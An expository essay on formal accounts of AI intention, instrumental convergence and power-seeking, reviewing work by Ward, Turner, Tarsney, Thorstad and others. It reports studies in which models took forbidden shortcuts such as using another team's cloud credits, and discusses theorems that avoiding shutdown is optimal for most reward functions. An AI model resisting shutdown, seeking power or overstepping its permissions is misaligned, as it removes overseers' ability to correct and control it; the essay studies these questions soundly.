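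Suppose the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which also counts as watching. In those settings, the system would get its utility whatever it showed, so it does not intentionally cause the user to watch. Ward and colleagues build on an earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), which can wrongly give the opposite result. If the sleeping user is the best outcome for the system, that definition implies that the system intends only this outcome, even though the system can't influence it.

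The reference set matters in the parcel example too. The robot intends to get the parcel, because recharging with the same chance of the parcel guaranteed would be worth 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6, more than 0.81. But guaranteeing the key doesn't improve recharging, since the episode ends before the robot can use it. To show that the robot intends to get the key, the reference set must also include the fourth plan, trying the lock directly, which is worth 0.9 with the key guaranteed.

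Requiring the smallest set of settings has an odd consequence. In settings where the lock will jam, guaranteeing the key adds nothing, so the smallest set leaves them out. On this definition, a robot that carries the key to a lock that then jams did not get the key *intentionally*, even though it did exactly what it would have done with a working lock. Ward and colleagues accept that intent should not depend on success, and argue that their definition meets this requirement because it uses the agent's own model of the world. But the robot's model already includes the possibility of a jam, so this doesn't help. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's notion of intending to *influence* a variable avoids the problem by fixing the variable in every setting. On that notion, the robot intends to influence whether it has the key, even if the lock jams.

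### What the theorems establish

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, then its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. The outcome would not have occurred if the agent had followed the alternative policy. An agent therefore can't intentionally cause something it believes it can't affect.

They also prove two results about the diagram.

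- Soundness: if an agent intentionally causes an outcome of O, the diagram has a directed path from the decision through O to a utility.
- Completeness: if a diagram has such a path, there are rules and probabilities for which some policy intentionally causes an outcome of O in some setting.

To prove completeness, Ward and colleagues let each variable on the path copy the one before it, so the utility depends entirely on what the decision does to O. The graphical test is the same as for instrumental control incentives, which supports their claim that intention captures instrumental goals. But the two definitions are not equivalent. The robot has an incentive on the battery, and Bob has one on the car he must pay for, but the robot does not intend what happens to the battery, and Bob does not intend what happens to the car.

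### Inferring intention from behaviour

The definition uses the agent's model of the world and its utility, which we usually can't observe directly. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version. They treat the agent as a *policy oracle*, a function that maps each intervention to the policy the agent then follows. An agent behaviourally intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome makes the agent change its policy, again with the smallest possible sets of variables and settings.

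They prove that this agrees with the subjective definition under two conditions. The agent must be *robustly optimal*, meaning its policy maximises expected utility under every intervention, and it must keep its original policy only if that policy is strictly better than the alternative.

In outline, the proof has two parts. If an optimal agent switches policies once we guarantee an outcome, the new policy must then be at least as good as the old one, which is what the subjective definition requires. Conversely, if the alternative becomes at least as good, the agent switches, but this part needs the condition about ties. If getting beans had no downside for the coffee robot, it might keep getting them when the kitchen was already full of them, and the test would miss the robot's intention.

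Robust optimality is a much stronger requirement, because the agent has to understand its environment. Suppose somebody changed the lock last night and the robot doesn't know. It fetches the key and gets no parcel. The test guarantees the outcome that the robot's policy actually produces, which is now *no parcel*. If the robot learns that it will get no parcel whatever it does, it recharges instead. Its policy has changed, so under a literal reading of the test, the robot fetched the key in order not to get the parcel.

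Potential-based reward shaping changes how an action's value is split between immediate and future terms. Apart from ties, it doesn't change the result of this test, because it preserves the optimal policies even in an MDP altered by an intervention. The test still doesn't separate means from ends, since the robot intends both the key and the parcel.

### The CoinRun agents and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural test to existing results from CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A second agent, which had trained with coins in many places, did change course when the coin was in front of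 it, so it satisfied the test.

This result is useful because both agents ran to the end and got the coin on the original levels. But it doesn't fully apply the definition, because Ward and colleagues say that checking every smallest set of outcomes is infeasible in practice. The result also depends on how we describe the outcomes. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that even with a working definition of intention, what counts as wanting a particular thing is still open to negotiation. For instance, an agent that goes to coins wherever they are may want coins or anything round and yellow, and we need further interventions to tell which.

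It is less clear how to apply the subjective definition to model-free agents, which have no model of the world to predict what their actions will cause. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that they can still have intentions, using a folk definition on which an agent intends a result if its attitude towards that result brought it about. The behavioural test also applies to these agents, but we have less reason to expect it to agree with the subjective definition for them.

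Ward and colleagues tested the language model GPT-4 for intention by adding a sentence to the prompt that guaranteed an outcome. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Because the answer changed once help was guaranteed, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

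In another demonstration, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped once the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple instead. When the researchers added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 steered the conversation towards monkeys until the user said the word, and then towards bananas. Like the coffee robot, it moved on to the next step once it had reached an intermediate goal.

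The last demonstration gave what looks like a false positive. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Because guaranteeing the user's knowledge changed the response, under the test GPT-4 counts as having intended to teach them to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the French text was about until the user named C-4. They compare this to a philosophical example in which Louis, on his way to kill his uncle, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because he didn't know who it was. Or GPT-4 may have known what it was translating, but the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to being harmless and less to being helpful. In that case,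 teaching the user may have been intentional.

The added sentence both guaranteed an outcome and named the explosive. A control prompt that named C-4 without saying that the user knew how to make it would help separate the two effects. This problem is common with language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that changing the context easily changes a model's beliefs, and that models readily interpret a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A prompt meant to change only the outcome can therefore change what the model believes or is trying to do.

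These are single conversations with a model from 2023, so they show how to apply the test but are weak evidence of how often language models have such intentions.

### Larger tests and newer models

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turns the test into multiple-choice benchmarks. In one, a model counts as intending to help if it chooses a helpful answer and then switches to a different helpful answer after learning that the first has already had its effect. For example, it might first suggest a painkiller for a headache, then suggest rest once the user has taken one. Larger models scored higher, and GPT-4 and the largest Claude, Llama and Mistral models scored almost perfectly. GPT-4 also wrote the questions, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes testing GPT-4 on them circular.

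Another benchmark tested whether models choose unethical actions as a means to a goal. In one example, the model has to help a user get a better job, and the only suitable job belongs to the user's boss. The model can suggest talking about career hopes or spreading rumours about the boss. In the comparison prompt, the boss's job is no longer the only option. No model's unethical choices consistently depended on whether they were needed. However, the definition requires the comparison to guarantee the outcome of the rumours, and this one only makes that outcome less useful. Some Llama models usually chose the unethical action in both versions, so they didn't meet the test's criterion for unethical intent.

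*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) makes a similar comparison on newer models, using real tools instead of multiple-choice answers. It tests ten models on seven office-like computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking cloud credits from another team. In both conditions of the most relevant pair, the rules permitted the shortcut, but it helped with the task in only one. The models took the shortcut in about 17 of 210 runs when it was useful and in about 1 of 210 when it was not.

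When the rules forbade the shortcut, models took it in 4 of 210 runs if the official procedure was available and in 37 of 210 if it was blocked. Since permission was the same in both conditions, this is good evidence that usefulness influenced the choice. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases across all conditions, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none, so the averages describe few individual models well.

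Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues avoid inferring the models' goals from these results. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, similarly argues that worrying behaviour in general can come from confusion as well as bad intent. It recommends forming several hypotheses about the cause and investigating them, and uses six test environments to practise this.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' definition but applies it to a system's design. An outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. This makes it possible to assess a system before it acts, but the intention is then arguably the designer's.

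### More than one decision

Both definitions assume a single decision. That decision can be the choice of a whole policy in an MDP, so the parcel example treats "fetch the key and unlock the door" as one plan. To judge fetching the key as a separate action, we can fix a policy for the later decisions, which amounts to stating a continuation. Everitt and colleagues trace this method to earlier work. If the continuation never unlocks the door, the key no longer affects the parcel, and the robot has no incentive to fetch the key.

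Ward and colleagues leave models with several decision variables to future work. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, takes a different approach and develops a quantitative measure of intention for agents in MDPs. For settings with several agents, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, show how to turn a causal model into a game in which each move is an intervention on an agent's variable. They can then analyse what the agents' strategies cause, but they don't define what the agents intend.

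### Intended effects and expected return

An agent either intends an outcome or does not, so intention can't be used to rank actions. A robot that forces the door and one that fetches the key both intend to get the parcel, although the first has an expected return of 0.6 and the second 0.81. Counting intended effects wouldn't help, because a longer plan has more of them whether or not it is better. Everitt and colleagues likewise say that their graphical results cannot be used to compare the strength of different incentives.

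We can get a scale from the quantities in their definition, though. The difference E[U] − E[U(X_d)] is the part of the return that the action produces through X, compared with decision d. Statisticians call this a natural indirect effect. Adding back what we subtracted gives

Q(a) = (E[U] − E[U(X_d)]) + E[U(X_d)]

An action has a higher return than another if its effect through X is larger and its remainder E[U(X_d)] is no smaller.

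This can fail without the condition on the remainder. If the trip for the key carries an effort penalty of more than 0.21, forcing the door is the better plan. Fetching the key still produces more value through the parcel (0.81 against 0.6), because the penalty is part of the remainder.

All of this assumes that the agent's model is right. A robot that doesn't know about the changed lock still fetches the key for the sake of the parcel, but its actual return is 0, while recharging would have earned 0.7. The action with the higher estimated return is the better one as long as each estimate is off by less than half the gap between them. The robot's estimates for fetching the key and for recharging differ by 0.11, so errors below 0.055 in each can't make it choose the wrong one.

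## Can an action be useful for most goals?

All the definitions so far require a specified goal. But some actions seem useful whatever the goal is. Earning money helps a person who wants to travel or to build a library, and a robot has to stay switched on to fetch parcels or to water plants. If there are such actions, we can predict something about an agent's behaviour without knowing its goal.

Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that some things raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Common examples are staying in operation, acquiring resources and preventing changes to its goals. This idea is called *instrumental convergence*, and later writers still quote Bostrom's statement of it.

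Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that the "and so" joins two different claims, because a thing can be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The formal definitions below avoid this gap by giving each agent a single reward or utility function that covers everything it cares about. An ideal agent then does whatever is most useful by that function, and the difficulty becomes knowing which functions agents are likely to have.

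As Tarsney explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), an early formal model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) divides the world into regions, and the agent allocates its resources among them at every step. Fixed rules determine how each region changes and how many new resources the allocation yields. The results therefore hold only for worlds that follow such rules, and later work tries to assume less about the world.

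### Averaging over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start with an MDP, remove its rewards, and draw a new reward for every state at random. They then calculate two quantities. The *optimality probability* of an action is the chance that the action is optimal under the rewards drawn. The *POWER* of a state measures how well an agent starting there can do on average, over all the rewards we might draw:

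POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over reward functions, and V*(s) is the optimal value of state s under each one. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets the reward for its present state whatever it does next. The discounts on later steps add up to γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), so dividing by this sum turns the total into an average reward per step.

Suppose that a robot stands in a hall with three rooms. It can reach each in one step and then stay there for good. We draw the three rooms' rewards independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. By symmetry, each room is the best with probability 1/3. The best reward is below x only if all three are, which has probability x³, so its expected value is

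∫₀¹ (1 − x³) dx = 3/4

The hall's POWER is therefore 3/4. With n rooms it would be n/(n + 1), so a hall with two rooms has a POWER of 2/3, and a dead end has 1/2.

These two numbers depend on different assumptions. Each room would be best with probability 1/3 whenever the rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution and there are no ties. But if each room were worth 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, the expected best reward would be only 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27.

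POWER also depends on how long the agent can stay in the states it can reach. Turner and colleagues describe a state where the agent can either stay or move to a neighbouring state, from which it must immediately return. With a discount of 0.9, the first state has a POWER of about 0.59. If the agent could also stay in the neighbouring state, the first state's POWER would be 2/3.

In the parcel example, the robot can end up with the parcel, with a full battery or with nothing. We draw the values of these three outcomes independently and uniformly, ignore delay, and allow the robot to give up once it has the key, as it sometimes did in the first section.

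| Action | Probability of being best | Expected POWER of the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fetch key | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Recharge | 0.35 | 0.5 |

Forcing the door is never the only best action. If the parcel is worth more to the robot than having nothing, fetching the key gets the parcel more often than forcing the door does. If having nothing is worth more, the robot can fetch the key and then give up. Forcing the door and recharging both lead to an expected POWER of 0.5, because the robot has no choices left after either. If the robot had to unlock the door once it had the key, fetching the key would also lead to 0.5.

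### What "most goals" means

These percentages depend on how goals are drawn, and a uniform draw is only one option. Turner and colleagues therefore define "most" by counting permutations. They take any reward function, or any distribution over reward functions, and permute the rewards among the states in every possible way. An action tends to be optimal compared with another if at least as many of these permutations favour it as favour the other.

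For example, suppose a door on the left leads to one room, a door on the right leads to two rooms, and the robot cannot come back. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the rooms in six ways. The left door is best in the two assignments that put the 3 behind it, and the right door is best in the other four.

At least as many reward assignments favour the right door as favour the left. If the left door is better under an assignment, swapping the reward in the left-hand room with the reward in one of the right-hand rooms makes the right door better. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so each one that favours the left door corresponds to a different one that favours the right.

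The theorems extend this argument to other MDPs. Each policy determines the discounted number of times the agent visits each state. Suppose that swapping some pairs of states turns every pattern of visits available from state s′ into one available from state s. Then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most reward distributions. For one action to be optimal at least as often as another, the agent must also have no other way into the two regions that those actions lead to. Otherwise, swapping the rewards could also change the value of the remaining actions.

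If the discount is close to 1, only the states in which the agent spends the long run matter, and optimal policies tend to lead to the larger set of them. Turner and colleagues apply this to a textbook grid with 11 states, in any of which the agent can stay. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, each state is equally likely to be the best place to stay. If one state represents shutdown, avoiding it is therefore optimal for 10/11 of reward functions. They add that if the agent will end up in the shutdown state unless it prevents this, prevention is optimal for the same 10/11, however complex it is, because the steps spent on it barely affect the discounted return.

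### More POWER, worse choice

An action that leads to more POWER can still be the wrong choice for most goals. In Turner and colleagues' own counterexample, the agent can reach any of three final states after going north, but only two of them after going northeast. The POWER is 3/4 after going north and 2/3 after going northeast. Yet north is best for only 1/3 of reward functions and northeast for 2/3, because north is a longer route to the two final states that are reachable either way.

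POWER and optimality probability measure different things here. Suppose the agent has to move now and will learn its goal on arrival. With almost no discounting, its expected return is the POWER of the state it reaches, so it should go north. An agent that already knows its goal should usually go northeast. Higher POWER therefore guarantees a higher return on average over the goals we might draw, but not for any particular goal.

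The average also assumes that the agent acts optimally from then on. Turner and colleagues note that there is a policy under which you choose the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore define another version of POWER, in which the agent follows the best policy it knows for each reward function.

Having more options helps an agent only if it can find them. In the paper's example, going left can lead to two final states, both easy to reach. Going right can lead to three, but only one is easy to reach, and the other two each require one exact action out of an astronomical number. With uniformly distributed rewards, an agent that can find every action has a POWER of 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that will never find the two rare actions also has 2/3 on the left, but only 1/2 on the right.

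### At least as good for every goal

Tarsney finds a condition that works for every goal, not just most, by comparing the lotteries that each action makes available. He uses finite decision trees with at least three possible outcomes, and assumes that the agent maximises the expected value of some utility function over the final outcomes. Each plan the agent could follow after an action produces a lottery, and the agent can mix plans at random.

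One action is at least as good as another for every utility function over outcomes if and only if it makes available every lottery that the other does. Tarsney's proof about inclusion contains both directions.

One direction is immediate. If x offers every lottery that y offers, then it offers y's best lottery too, whatever the utility function.

For the converse, suppose that y offers a lottery ℓ that x doesn't. With three outcomes, we can draw every lottery as a point in a triangle. Because the agent can mix plans, x's lotteries form a convex shape, one without dents or holes, and ℓ lies outside it. We can draw a straight line that separates ℓ from this shape. A utility function that rises as we cross the line towards ℓ ranks ℓ above everything x offers, so y is better for that function. With more outcomes, a flat surface replaces the line.

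Each lottery in the parcel example lists the probabilities of (parcel, full battery, nothing). Forcing the door gives (0.6, 0, 0.4). With the key, the robot can unlock the door, which gives (0.9, 0, 0.1), or give up, which gives (0, 0, 1). If it unlocks the door with probability 2/3 and otherwise gives up, it gets (0.6, 0, 0.4), the same lottery as forcing the door. So fetching the key is at least as good as forcing the door for every utility function over these outcomes. Recharging gives (0, 1, 0), which the robot can't get after fetching the key, so some owners will prefer recharging. If the robot could still recharge after fetching the key, fetching the key would be at least as good as both.

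Expected utility here equals expected return if each outcome has a fixed reward at the end and the discount is 1. With a discount of 0.9, getting the parcel now and getting it one step later are different outcomes, worth 1 and 0.9. Fetching the key then no longer allows every outcome that forcing the door does, because the robot can't get the parcel now if it fetches the key. An owner who has no use for a late parcel should have the robot force the door. The guarantee covers such cases only if we describe outcomes in enough detail to capture everything the return depends on, and the more detail we add, the less often one action's possible outcomes include all of another's.

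Checking outcomes one at a time isn't enough, even if we extend the comparison of goal probabilities to every possible goal. Suppose a robot has two further options.

- Option x lets it choose between (0.6, 0, 0.4) and (0, 0.6, 0.4). It can try for the parcel or for the battery, and it fails 40% of the time.
- Option y gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). It always gets one of the two, with equal chances.

If only the parcel or only the battery counts, x scores 0.6 and y scores 0.5. If the owner wants the robot to end up with nothing, x scores 0.4 and y scores 0. But if the parcel and the battery are both worth 1, y scores 1 and x scores only 0.6. Mixing the two plans under x doesn't help, because every mixture still leaves the robot with nothing 40% of the time.

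With independent uniform utilities, x is better for 11/15 of utility functions, or about 73%. It is also better for each outcome alone, but it is the wrong choice for an owner who would be happy with either the parcel or the battery.

### Weak, strict and absolute convergence

Inclusion for every goal is a strong requirement, so Tarsney also asks what an agent with randomly drawn goals would probably choose. He assumes that every outcome is equally likely to get a given utility, that every region of possible utility functions has positive probability, and that the agent almost surely doesn't value all outcomes equally. If two options are equally good, the agent picks one at random.

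A relation between options is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked option as the lower-ranked one. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every draw that meets the three assumptions. Tarsney tests four ways of making "more power" precise.

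| Relation | When x has more power than y | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | x offers all of y's lotteries and at least one other | Strict |
| Interiority | x offers all of y's lotteries and every lottery close to them | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | After we relabel the outcomes, x offers all of y's lotteries and at least one other | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | After we relabel the outcomes, x offers all of y's lotteries and every lottery close to them | Strict |

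Inclusion is strictly convergent because the larger option is never worse, and the line argument above gives a utility function for which it is better. The larger option is still better if we change that function slightly, so the goals for which it is better have a positive probability. But many agents are indifferent. For example, an agent that likes room A best has no reason to prefer a hall with rooms A, B and C to one with only A and B.

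Interiority means that x offers every lottery close to y's best one. This rules out ties unless the agent values all outcomes equally, because the agent can shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one and do better than y. For example, an agent that doesn't value three rooms equally always prefers choosing among them to a lottery that picks one at random, because it values the best room above the average.

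Under permuted inclusion, x only needs to offer a relabelled copy of what y offers. Since relabelling doesn't affect how likely a random agent is to prefer something, the agent is at least as likely to choose x. But the extra lotteries x offers may not make the agent more likely to choose it. In Tarsney's example, going up gives three outcomes with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down allows a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Going down therefore offers a copy of up's lottery with the first two outcomes exchanged, plus another lottery. But the agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it prefers the second to the first, and these preferences are equally likely.

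With permuted interiority, the extra lotteries do matter. For a random goal, y and its relabelled copy inside x are equally likely to be better. For some goals the two are almost equally good, and x is better than both because it also offers slightly better lotteries around the copy. These include some goals for which y is slightly better than the copy, so x is more likely than y to be better for a random goal.

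The preference is still not certain. Suppose that y gives the first outcome with probability 0.8 and each of the others with 0.1, while x offers every lottery close to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). An agent that cares only about the first outcome chooses y. (Tarsney's own example compares a free choice between two outcomes with a coin toss between two others. That requires a looser notion of interior than the one he defines, because the free choice doesn't offer *every* lottery close to an even chance of its two outcomes, such as those with a small chance of a third.)

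None of the four relations ranks every pair of options, and Tarsney proves that no convergent relation could. Suppose there are three outcomes and the agent can either eliminate one or boost one. Eliminating one gives each of the other two a probability of 1/2. Boosting one gives it a probability of 3/5 and each of the others 1/5.

An agent with utilities of 1, 1 and 0 is easy to please. It should eliminate the bad outcome, which gives an expected utility of 1, rather than boost a good one, which gives 4/5. An agent with utilities of 1, 0 and 0 is hard to please and should boost the good outcome, because that gives 3/5 and elimination gives only 1/2. Elimination is therefore the more likely choice if agents are drawn from a distribution where most are easy to please, and boosting is more likely if most are hard to please. A ranking that must hold for both distributions cannot rank these two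 actions.

A numerical score can't solve this. Tarsney considers a score that finds the highest probability the agent can give each set of outcomes, then averages over all the sets. Elimination scores about 0.69 and boosting about 0.65, but agents that are hard to please still prefer boosting. POWER can rank any two states only because we first choose a distribution over rewards, and a different distribution can reverse the ranking.

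### Is the result trivial?

Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, objects that one can define "power" so that it is useful by definition. If power is the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, then saying that it is useful adds nothing new. Gallow was commenting on a slightly different definition, but the same worry applies to inclusion, since it is unsurprising that extra options do no harm when you give up nothing to get them.

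Tarsney agrees that his results on inclusion and interiority are elementary, but replies that they have consequences for what agents will risk. In the earlier example of three rooms, an agent that values one room at 1 and everything else at 0 gets 1 from a free choice and 1/3 from a random draw. It would therefore accept any risk below 2/3 of getting nothing to choose for itself. Under inclusion alone, some agents would take such a risk, but under interiority, every agent that isn't indifferent among outcomes would take a small enough one.

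He also argues that these relations cover several familiar examples. If an agent that stays in operation can always do nothing, then surviving leaves it with every option that being destroyed would, and usually more. Free information never removes a lottery from the agent's options, because the agent can ignore what it learns. The argument is weaker for resources such as money or computing power, because it assumes that they help with *every* goal.

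Turner and colleagues answer the charge of triviality differently. Their north and northeast example shows that seeking POWER isn't optimal by definition, so we need a theorem to establish when it tends to be optimal.

Both answers show that the results have content, but not that they apply often. Tarsney says that real options are rarely, if ever, related by inclusion or interiority, because most choices involve giving something up. He expects his results to be more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining almost complete control over outcomes, since being able to bring about any outcome with certainty includes everything else. He thinks we may learn little from convergence in a world with many competing agents, where seeking power requires sacrifices and rarely gets anyone close to such control.

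Gallow also doubts that the results support fears about AI systems disempowering humanity. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that agents may tend to favour keeping options open, but that disempowering humans could close options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Tarsney likewise points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping the others suggested, each has complete power over the order. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, but leaves the exact conditions open.

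### Do permuted goals tell us about real agents?

Thorstad's main objection is that we can't learn how an agent will behave by counting permutations. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but not one he could easily have ended up with. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, a crime has the highest value under most permutations, but he is no more likely to commit one. In the same way, avoiding shutdown may be best under most permutations of an agent's rewards even though its training has reliably given it other values.

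Turner and colleagues concede that some permutations are more likely than others, but argue that ordinary tasks, such as cleaning a room, creating a vaccine and making coffee, also seem to favour power-seeking. An agent that is no longer running can't earn a reward for any of these tasks. This is a reasonable argument that staying in operation is useful for the goals people actually set, but it depends on what those goals are, not on a count of permutations.

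Showing that power is useful for most goals doesn't establish how far an agent would go to get it. Thorstad argues that the feared catastrophe requires many agents to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is a much stronger claim. He adds that shutdown avoidance explains why we might fail to stop an agent that already had a dangerous goal, but not why an agent would have one. An agent can also seek POWER, in the sense of being well placed to achieve its goals, when its goal is harmless, such as saving the whales.

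Tarsney argues that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power for its own sake than to like it, so agents might still choose power more often than not. Thorstad argues that we do know something about these agents' preferences, because we train them. They disagree less than it seems, because Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems resemble random ones.

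Thorstad reports, as a sign of what training can do, that GPT-4o refused when asked to consider giving every living human tumours to speed up cancer research. This is weak evidence, because it is one chat answer from an older model. In Zhou and Ackerman's writing tasks, stated preferences poorly predicted even how hard a model would work.

### Counting the same room a million times

The counts also depend on how we divide the world into states. Suppose the left door leads to rooms A and B and the right door to room C. With independent rewards, the left door is best with probability 2/3. If we instead describe room C as a million states, one for each arrangement of dust, let the robot choose among them, and draw a separate reward for each, the right door is almost certain to be best, although nothing in the building has changed. We can also add a record of all past actions to the state, so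 that the possible histories form an evenly branching tree in which every state has the same POWER.

Turner once accepted this objection, but in *MDPs are not subjective* he replies that the agent's implementation and the task's dynamics determine the MDP. If the robot's sensors and software can't register the dust, room C is one state, however an observer describes it.

This determines which states exist, but not how goals are distributed over them. If we split room C into a million states and give each the reward that room C had before, the left door is still best with probability 2/3. The answer changes only when we draw the million rewards independently, which assumes that the robot cares a great deal about dust, and a robot that can detect dust might not care about it.

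Tarsney's relations have a version of the same problem. If we count ending up with nothing and a jammed lock as a different outcome from ending up with nothing and a damaged door, then fetching the key no longer offers the lottery that forcing the door offers.

Thorstad makes the point by changing the world instead of its description. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it moves freely among harmless activities such as counting sheep. Suppose there are 97 dream states and three ordinary rooms, and the agent can stay in any of them permanently. With independent rewards and very little discounting, 97% of goals then favour entering Dreamland.

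He argues that this leaves defenders of the theorems with two options. If they accept the result, engineers can deal with shutdown avoidance by building a Dreamland. If they reply that a sensible agent would see all the dream states as much the same, they can no longer use the fact that shutdown is only one state to infer that agents will avoid it.

Turner's reply about redescription doesn't help here, because the dream states really are different and the agent could tell them apart. The theorem holds for an agent with independent rewards, and such an agent would usually enter Dreamland. But it is hard to see why training would give an agent strong, unrelated preferences among ways of counting sheep. Anyone who discounts the dream states on these grounds also needs a reason to think that training spreads an agent's values more evenly over states outside Dreamland.

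## Can usefulness be measured without naming a goal?

POWER averages over goals, so it depends on how likely we take each goal to be. Two other measures don't use goals. *Empowerment* is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about its later state. *Instrumental divergence* is how far apart the outcome distributions of the available actions are. We can calculate both for a robot without knowing its goal, but for the same reason we can't use either to judge whether an outcome is good.

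### Two rooms with two levers

Suppose a robot can enter one of two rooms, each with two levers. Pulling any of the four levers leads to one of two outcomes. In room 1, the left lever gives the first outcome with probability 0.9 and the right lever with probability 0.1. In room 2, both levers always give the first outcome.

Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, defines instrumental divergence as the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each action's outcome distribution with the average of the two. If the distributions are P₁ and P₂ and their average is M, then

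ID = ½ Σ P₁(o) log₂[P₁(o)/M(o)] + ½ Σ P₂(o) log₂[P₂(o)/M(o)]

where the sums run over the outcomes o. In room 1, M gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, so each sum is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53, and the divergence is 0.53 bits. In room 2, both distributions equal M, so every logarithm is 0. With two actions, the highest possible value is 1 bit, when no outcome can follow from both.

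Empowerment takes two more definitions. The entropy of a random quantity, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures our uncertainty about it. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for something certain. The mutual information between the action A and the next state S′ is

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

which is how much our uncertainty about the next state falls, on average, when we learn the action. This depends on how often the agent takes each action. If the robot always pulls the left lever, learning what it did tells us nothing new. The *channel capacity* is the highest mutual information that any mix of actions can achieve. The term comes from communications engineering, and here the action is the message sent and the later state is the message received.

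Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined empowerment in 2005 as this capacity. Over n steps, the message is the whole sequence of actions:

Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s)

where the maximum runs over all probability distributions over sequences. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the two extremes: 0 bits if the agent's actions change nothing, and log₂ N bits if it can bring about any of N states at will.

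In room 1, if the robot pulls each lever half the time, H(S′) is 1 bit and H(S′ | A) is 0.47 bits. The difference is 0.53 bits, and no other mix gives a larger difference. In room 2, the difference is 0.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental divergence | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| Empowerment (one step) | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| Best return if the first outcome is worth 1 and the second 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
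| Best return if the second outcome is worth 1 and the first 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The two measures agree here because the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the mutual information for an agent that takes both actions equally often, and in room 1 that mix maximizes the mutual information. They can differ slightly. In the parcel example, a robot at the door with the key can either give up or unlock the door, which gets the parcel with probability 0.9. The divergence between these actions is 0.758 bits and the empowerment is 0.763 bits, because the most informative mix unlocks the door 46% of the time rather than 50%.

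Neither measure takes success into account. At the closed door, one-step empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, because forcing the door, fetching the key and recharging lead to results that never overlap. It would still be 1.58 bits if forcing the door always failed.

### When flexibility pays

If the robot knows that the first outcome is the valuable one, it should enter room 2, where it has no control. Control can be useful when the robot has to choose a room before it knows which outcome will be valuable. Suppose the first outcome is the valuable one with probability q, and the second otherwise, and the robot finds out which before it pulls a lever. Room 1 then has an expected return of 0.9 whatever q is, and room 2 has an expected return of q, so room 1 is better when q is below 0.9.

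To benefit from flexibility, the robot has to learn which outcome is valuable before it pulls a lever. If q is 0.5 and it learns this only afterward, both rooms have an expected return of 0.5. So both measures track flexibility, which is useful when goals are unknown or changing and the agent can still respond to them.

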